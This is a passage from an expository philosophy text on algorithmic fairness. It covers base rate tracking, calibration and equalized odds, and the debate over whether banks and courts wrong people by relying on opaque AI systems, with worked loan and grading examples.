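In 2022, Benjamin Eva proposed a different standard, *base rate tracking*, which requires the gap between a group's average risk score and its base rate to be the same for all groups. Eva shows how this differs from calibration with the example of an insurance algorithm that scores four equal-sized sets of drivers by credit rating alone. Hu (2024) discusses this example in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*.

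| Drivers | Actual risk | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

Young and old drivers both have an average risk of 3.75% and an average score of 7.5%, so the algorithm tracks base rates. It isn't calibrated, because old drivers who score 5% have a lower actual risk than young drivers with the same score. Eva considers the algorithm fair to both age groups. Hu replies that lenient treatment of old drivers with bad credit is little consolation to an old driver with good credit.

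Eva's argument for base rate tracking includes a lender that relies on zip codes, and he locates the unfairness in the predictions themselves. Grant answers with a case that violates base rate tracking but, he argues, is not unfair. To take a simple example that is not Grant's, suppose a court detains people whose risk score is above 50%. Everyone in both groups has a 10% risk, but the system gives one group scores of 10% and the other scores of 20%. The average scores don't track the base rates, but the court correctly releases everyone. Eva could still say that the predictions are unfair even though they harm nobody, and he has since defended his standard in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (2024).

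Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove that the two standards conflict as well. They do not cite Grant. Their version of equalized odds concerns average scores, and the proof is short. For any group, let $\mu$ be the base rate, $f^+$ the average score of people without the feature, and $f^-$ the average amount by which the scores of people with it fall short of 1. Then

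$$\text{average score}-\mu = f^+ - \mu(f^+ + f^-).$$

Equalized odds requires $f^+$ and $f^-$ to be the same in both groups, and base rate tracking requires the left-hand side to be the same. Both conditions can hold only if $\mu$ is also the same or if $f^+$ and $f^-$ are zero, which means perfect prediction.

The theorem concerns people classified by what happens, so it doesn't directly apply to Grant's version, which classifies them by their chances. Suppose everyone in one room has a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads, and everyone in another has a coin with a 0.2 chance. Hedden's algorithm, which reads each coin's chance from its label, tracks base rates, is calibrated and misclassifies nobody in Grant's sense, even though the base rates differ and some predictions will fail. Grant's revision therefore narrows the conflict between the standards, but only where the algorithm has access to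 the chances.

### Long's objection

Robert Long, whose paper Grant had commented on in 2019, argues that unequal error rates give nobody grounds for complaint. He imagines a teacher who marks papers that deserve either an A or a B. In each of the class's two sections, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct.

- In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs, two of them by mistake, so 10% of the A papers get a B.
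- In Section 2, 10 papers deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 20 Bs, four of them by mistake, so 40% of the A papers get a B.

Filbert, a student in Section 2, deserved an A but got a B. He complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as he would have been in Section 1. Long answers that the grading was the same in both sections, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in the other one. Without such a reason he has no complaint about procedural fairness, and if nobody has a complaint, the inequality isn't unfair.

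Grant can't answer this as he answers Hedden, because deserving an A is a categorical qualification, so he too would calculate error rates of 10% and 40%. Grant and Long disagree about which probability is Filbert's risk. Long takes it to be 20%, the share of Bs that are mistaken, because the teacher can know that when giving a B. Grant's criterion uses the chance that a paper deserving an A gets a B.

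The example also leaves out why the teacher makes so many more mistakes with Section 2's good papers. If the A papers in both sections were equally easy to recognise and the teacher used the same method on each, about the same share in each section would get a B. Section 2's reputation may have influenced the teacher. In that case Filbert would have had a better chance in Section 1, and his complaint is sound. Or the good papers in Section 2 may have been closer to the borderline, in which case Filbert's paper would have fared no better in Section 1, and Long is right.

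This suggests that unequal error rates are a reason to look for unfair treatment but don't always amount to it. Hedden similarly thinks that violations of these standards may be evidence of unfairness. Grant wants the stronger conclusion that fairness requires equalized odds, and the borderline papers are a problem for it.

Long's other main objection is that equalizing error rates usually means applying different thresholds to people with the same estimated risk, which can hurt the group it is supposed to protect. If COMPAS scores determined who received a cash benefit for high-risk defendants, equal false-positive rates would require a higher threshold for black defendants, and fewer of them would get the money. Grant thinks Long's further objections can be answered but does not answer them in the paper.

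### What Grant concedes

Grant accepts that his version of equalized odds normally conflicts with calibration when base rates differ. In some cases race may be evidence of risk that no other available information captures, and a system would then have to use racial profiling to be calibrated.

Suppose that everyone has either a 10% or a 70% chance of reoffending, and a court detains anyone whose estimated risk is above 50% but can't tell which people are high-risk. Group 1 has 50 high-risk people out of 100 and Group 2 has 80 out of 100, so their average risks are 40% and 58%. A calibrated system that uses group membership gives everyone their group's average. The court then releases all of Group 1 and detains all of Group 2, including its 20 low-risk members. If the system ignores group membership, everyone scores 49% and is released. That satisfies Grant's criterion, but the court releases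 130 high-risk people instead of 50.

Hedden considers a similar conflict and would rather let the system use group membership than give up calibration. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, offers some support for the opposite choice by arguing that people don't ordinarily think a hiring process is unfairly biased just because it lacks calibration.

Grant also concedes that nobody can check perfectly whether a system meets his criterion for procedural fairness. Chances cannot be observed, so an auditor would have to estimate them, probably from the same kind of records that the system uses. If those records make low-risk people from poor neighbourhoods look dangerous, the auditor may make the same mistake and find nothing wrong. The criterion is therefore hardest to apply where evidentiary unfairness is worst.

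Finally, he does not explain why fairness demands equalized odds, though he says a full defence would need to, and he points to an argument by Clinton Castro about predicting reoffending. A principle from Loi, Herlitz and Heidari's *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* might help. They hold that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have equal prospects. If being low-risk is what justifies release, low-risk people in different groups should have the same prospect of release.

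Sune Holm tried to base standards of this kind on John Broome's theory that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, object that Broome's principle concerns each individual's own chances, while these standards equalize only group averages. In *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*, Castro tries to defend a revised version of Holm's idea. Castro and Loi's objection also applies to Grant's criterion if that criterion compares group averages, since two groups can have the same average chance of error while some qualified people in each face a much higher chance.

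The criterion also takes people's qualifications as given. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan point out in *Fairness and Machine Fairness* that equalized odds can miss unfairness when a protected characteristic such as race has affected the qualifications themselves. For example, an applicant may be likely to default because earlier discrimination kept her family poor, and a lender may correctly classify her as high-risk.

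### Later work on the same question

Hu mentions Grant only in a note, as one of the philosophers who defend standards that others have dismissed. She does not discuss his argument, but her objection is relevant to it. Everyone belongs to many groups, and statistics for different groups can give different probabilities for the same person. This raises the question of which group to use, which philosophers call the *reference class problem*. In Hu's example, an algorithm gives Emily a risk score of 8. Among people with that score, the chance of the outcome is 80% for white people, 67.5% for women and 70% for 20-year-old white women.

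Hu mainly criticizes the claim that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for everybody, but she argues that the problem affects every attempt to get from group statistics to fairness for individuals. Grant could partly reply by appealing to objective chances, because Emily would have her own chance whichever group one puts her in. He would still have to say which groups are relevant. An imperfect procedure can't have equal error rates across every possible grouping, since one could always compare the people it gets wrong with the people it gets right.

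Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, look for a way around the conflict between calibration and equalized odds. They introduce Spanning, a condition weaker than calibration. Every calibrated system satisfies it, and it is consistent with equalized odds even when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect.

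## What do Grant, Behrends and Basl say is owed to people judged by opaque systems?

David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue that people who make important decisions about others owe them *duties of consideration*, and that using an opaque system sometimes violates those duties. A system is *opaque* when people, sometimes including the experts who built it, do not understand how it gets from input to output.

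A system may be opaque because a company keeps its method secret, as Taylor (2023) notes in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, but some systems are opaque even to their designers. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes how this happens with neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples. Engineers can inspect any calculation, but there are too many to review them all, and none has a readable meaning on its own. This makes mistakes hard to foresee, such as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light.

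Many people think it is wrong to refuse someone a loan or parole because of an opaque system's output, but Grant and colleagues point out that there is no widely accepted account of why. An opaque system might be more accurate than a person and no more biased, so inaccuracy and discrimination can't fully explain what is wrong.

### The collaboration

Basl is a philosopher at Northeastern University who works on bioethics, the philosophy of biology and the ethics of AI. On the *Research* page of his website, he lists the value of transparency in algorithmic decisions among the questions he has tried to answer, along with which sorts of things have a welfare and whether it would be unethical to create a conscious AI. He wrote *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, a book on environmental ethics.

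Grant, Behrends and Basl first presented the argument at the Rocky Mountain Ethics Congress in August 2020, with the phrase "beyond transparency and accountability" in the title. They had changed "accountability" to "explanation" by the time of an online seminar in January 2021, and they kept that wording when *Philosophical Studies* published the paper.

### The argument

In the seminar abstract, Grant and colleagues propose starting with what decision-makers owe to decision-subjects in general. They call it a mistake to start, as the debate about "black boxes" usually does, with what transparency is and what to do without it. They distinguish two kinds of consideration, evidential and moral. In the published abstract, they call decision-makers' duties "epistemic and practical", meaning that the duties concern both what to believe about a person and what to do.

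The two abstracts give the conclusion and its main parts but not the steps between them. The following loan example, which is not from Grant, Behrends and Basl, is one way to fill them in. Ana, who runs a delivery business, asks a bank for a loan to buy a van. Her income halved two years ago while she was caring for her dying father but has since recovered. An opaque system gives her a low score, and the loan officer turns her down.

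On the epistemic side, the officer should give proper weight to the evidence about whether Ana will repay. A bad year is weaker evidence of future default once the officer knows the reason for it. But the officer can't tell whether the system counted that year, or how heavily. If she raises the score to allow for the reason, she may be correcting for a year the system had already discounted.

On the practical side, the officer should give proper weight to Ana's interests and claims. Whether the bank should refuse her depends partly on how much she needs the van, even if its estimate that she has a 15% chance of defaulting is perfect. It may also depend on what the estimate is based on, since the bank might be entitled to hold missed payments against her but not the neighbourhood she grew up in. Because the score is opaque, the officer can't tell which of these it reflects.

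The argument, on this reconstruction, is as follows:

1. The bank owes Ana due consideration of the evidence about her and of her interests and claims.
2. It can't give her that without knowing, at least roughly, what its decision is based on.
3. If it relies on an opaque system, it doesn't know.
4. So it violates a duty to Ana, which is a weighty reason against using the system.

Grant and colleagues claim only that automated systems *sometimes* violate these duties, and even a weighty reason can be outweighed, so their conclusion is not a ban. They also hold that how much transparency is required, and what kind, depends on the context. A bank that used an opaque system to choose which advertisements to show Ana would presumably owe her much less.

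The second step is the most disputable. Defenders of opaque systems can say that the bank considers Ana's evidence properly if it uses the method that makes the best use of that evidence, whether or not anyone at the bank understands the method.

### When the opaque system is more accurate

Grant and colleagues write that their account can meet three major challenges to the moral importance of transparency. They do not name them in the abstract, but any account of this kind has to answer the objection that opaque systems can be more accurate. Suppose the bank has 1,000 applicants. Its officers, using a scorecard they understand, judge 80% of them correctly. The opaque system judges 90% correctly, so it makes 100 mistakes, while the officers make 200.

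Several philosophers would tell the bank to use the system. Buijsman discusses Alex John London, who argues that doctors often lack a theory of why a treatment works, and that preferring explainable systems to accurate ones can leave patients undiagnosed. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma hold that a reliable process is enough to justify believing its results. Their standard for reliability requires more than good test results, so a program that predicted criminality from faces would fail it however well it did in testing. Maya Krishnan adds that auditors can find discrimination from the distribution of outcomes, without understanding the system.

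This objection is strongest against the epistemic duty. If the duty is to have well-supported beliefs about Ana, the opaque system helps the bank fulfil it. To avoid this result, Grant and colleagues must argue that the bank's duty to consider Ana's own evidence goes beyond a duty to be right about her as often as possible. Criminal trials offer some support for such a duty. Buijsman cites Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie's view that a defendant should have the chance to be heard even when the court doesn't need it to reach the right result. But this reasoning may not apply to loans, since Ana might reasonably prefer the procedure that is less likely to refuse her by mistake.

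The practical duty is easier to defend, because accurate predictions of default don't determine which grounds for refusal are acceptable. Still, the bank could treat the opaque prediction as one input and weigh the moral considerations itself. Opacity would then matter only where the source of a prediction affects how much it should count, as with Ana's old neighbourhood. This objection is narrower than the one many people have to black boxes, but more defensible.

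In the accurate version of the case, the bank has a reason not to use the system and a strong reason to use it. Calling the first reason "weighty" doesn't settle whether it outweighs 100 mistakes, some of which would wrongly deny people loans.

Buijsman argues that the choice is often less stark, because an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions when a person makes the final call. In one experiment he describes, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then saw the output of a system with 86% accuracy and could change their answers. They were right 55.5% of the time before seeing it and 53.9% afterwards. Buijsman attributes this to people keeping their first answer in 72% of disagreements with the system. That can't fully explain the drop, because keeping an answer doesn't change the score. Some people must also have switched from right answers to wrong ones.

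People can also trust a system too much. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

These findings apply to Ana's bank only if its officers, rather than the system, have the final say. They also don't show that explanations would solve the problem. In several experiments, showing people which features had influenced an output brought little or no improvement. Buijsman replies that those methods also failed to make people understand the system, and points to a few studies in which explanations designed for the task did reduce overreliance. He concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results once all this is taken into account, there is no outcome-based argument against it. The case against it would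 then have to rest on the duties of consideration, alone or with other arguments about procedure.

### Human opacity

Another familiar objection is that people are opaque too, so we shouldn't demand more transparency of software. A loan officer may not know why she distrusted an applicant, and her stated reasons may not be the real ones. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) argue that a double standard is justified in two kinds of situation, where algorithms should be more transparent than people.

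Grant and colleagues don't need a double standard for people and machines, because the duties they describe fall on whoever makes the decision, whatever tools they use. An officer who turns Ana down on a hunch fails to consider her properly, just as an officer who copies an opaque score does. This is an advantage of starting from what people owe one another, but it also limits what the argument can show about replacing people with machines. If the bank's officers mostly go by hunches, the bank may violate no new duty by switching to an opaque system, and the argument supports reforming the whole procedure more than keeping the officers.

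### The right to an explanation

Vredenburgh, in *The right to explanation* (2022), bases the case against opacity on the decision-subject's interest in *informed self-advocacy*. Ana needs to know the bank's rules so that she can plan her application, and its reasons for refusing her so that she can challenge a mistake. Vredenburgh's argument covers human bureaucracies as well as algorithms, and one of her examples is Kafka's *The Trial*. Vaassen, in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022), makes the related argument that opacity threatens people's autonomy by hiding how they could affect decisions about them, even if the system is reliable and other worries about it have been resolved.

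A bank can respect a right to an explanation without fulfilling a duty of consideration, and vice versa. Suppose the bank uses a program that refuses everyone whose income has dropped in the past three years, and it tells Ana so. She knows when to reapply, but nobody has considered why her income fell. Or suppose an officer studies her file with great care but sends a one-line refusal, which leaves her unable to contest the decision. Both kinds of treatment seem objectionable, so the two accounts are better seen as complementary than as competing.

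The duty of consideration has a practical advantage, since the bank can fulfil it without producing an explanation that satisfies Ana. Taylor argues that such explanations are hard to get. A useful explanation would identify *difference makers*, factors without which the decision would have gone the other way, and would let Ana check the decision for fairness or plan what to do next. This information is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to extract from opaque systems. The case for a right also has to be strong enough to justify the burden of meeting it. Taylor therefore recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes.

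Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, similarly argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, though they accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes. Grant and colleagues could agree, since they derive the need for transparency from the context and don't assert a general right to it. Taylor's difficulty is a more serious problem for them, because if nobody can find out what made the difference in Ana's case, the bank can't either, and it will struggle to check whether it gave her evidence the right weight.

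Someone can also know exactly how a system reached a decision without knowing whether the decision was right. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a program used to allocate extra medical care had predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs, and so underestimated the needs of black patients. A person could follow every step of such a calculation and miss the problem.

A bank might therefore leave its scoring system opaque and have a second program write a justification for each decision. An officer who checks the reasons against Ana's file, and would reject the recommendation if they were bad, may well be giving Ana due consideration, even though those reasons did not produce the score. But if the officer only reads the text and signs, Ana is no better off, and a fluent justification may make a bad refusal harder to notice.

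### Using opaque systems without deferring to them

Buijsman does not discuss Grant, Behrends and Basl, but his proposal fits their argument well. He proposes not using opaque systems for decisions that people need explained. For example, one health insurer's system automatically pays claims that score highly enough. All other claims go to an employee, who assesses them without AI assistance and pays many of them. A person therefore reviews every claim before it is rejected. In another example, a system for suspected sepsis suggests which tests to run, and doctors base the diagnosis on the results, which they understand.

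Ana's bank could copy the insurer. Suppose the opaque system approves 600 of the 1,000 applicants and is wrong about 30 of them. If it also decided the other 400, it would be wrong about 70, for a total of 100 mistakes. If officers decided those 400 instead and got 80% right, they would be wrong about 80, for a total of 110. The remaining cases are probably harder than average, but even if the officers got only 70% right, the total would be 150, compared with the original 200. On these invented numbers, the bank could give everyone it refused a proper hearing and keep much of the gain in accuracy.

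Another option is to use a system that people can understand. In November 2022 Grant gave a talk called "Simple Models Promote Procedural Fairness" at the PPE Society's annual meeting in New Orleans. No paper with that title appears in his department's running list of publications. The duties of consideration suggest one reason to favour simple models. If the bank used a scorecard with five factors, the officer could see how many points Ana had lost for her bad year and decide whether to restore them.

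The bank might not lose much accuracy by doing this. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, so a bank should test a simple model before assuming it needs an opaque one. But a simple model also carries a risk for Ana, because a scorecard with five factors has no place for the reason her income fell. An officer who follows it mechanically will overlook that reason, just as one who follows an opaque model would.
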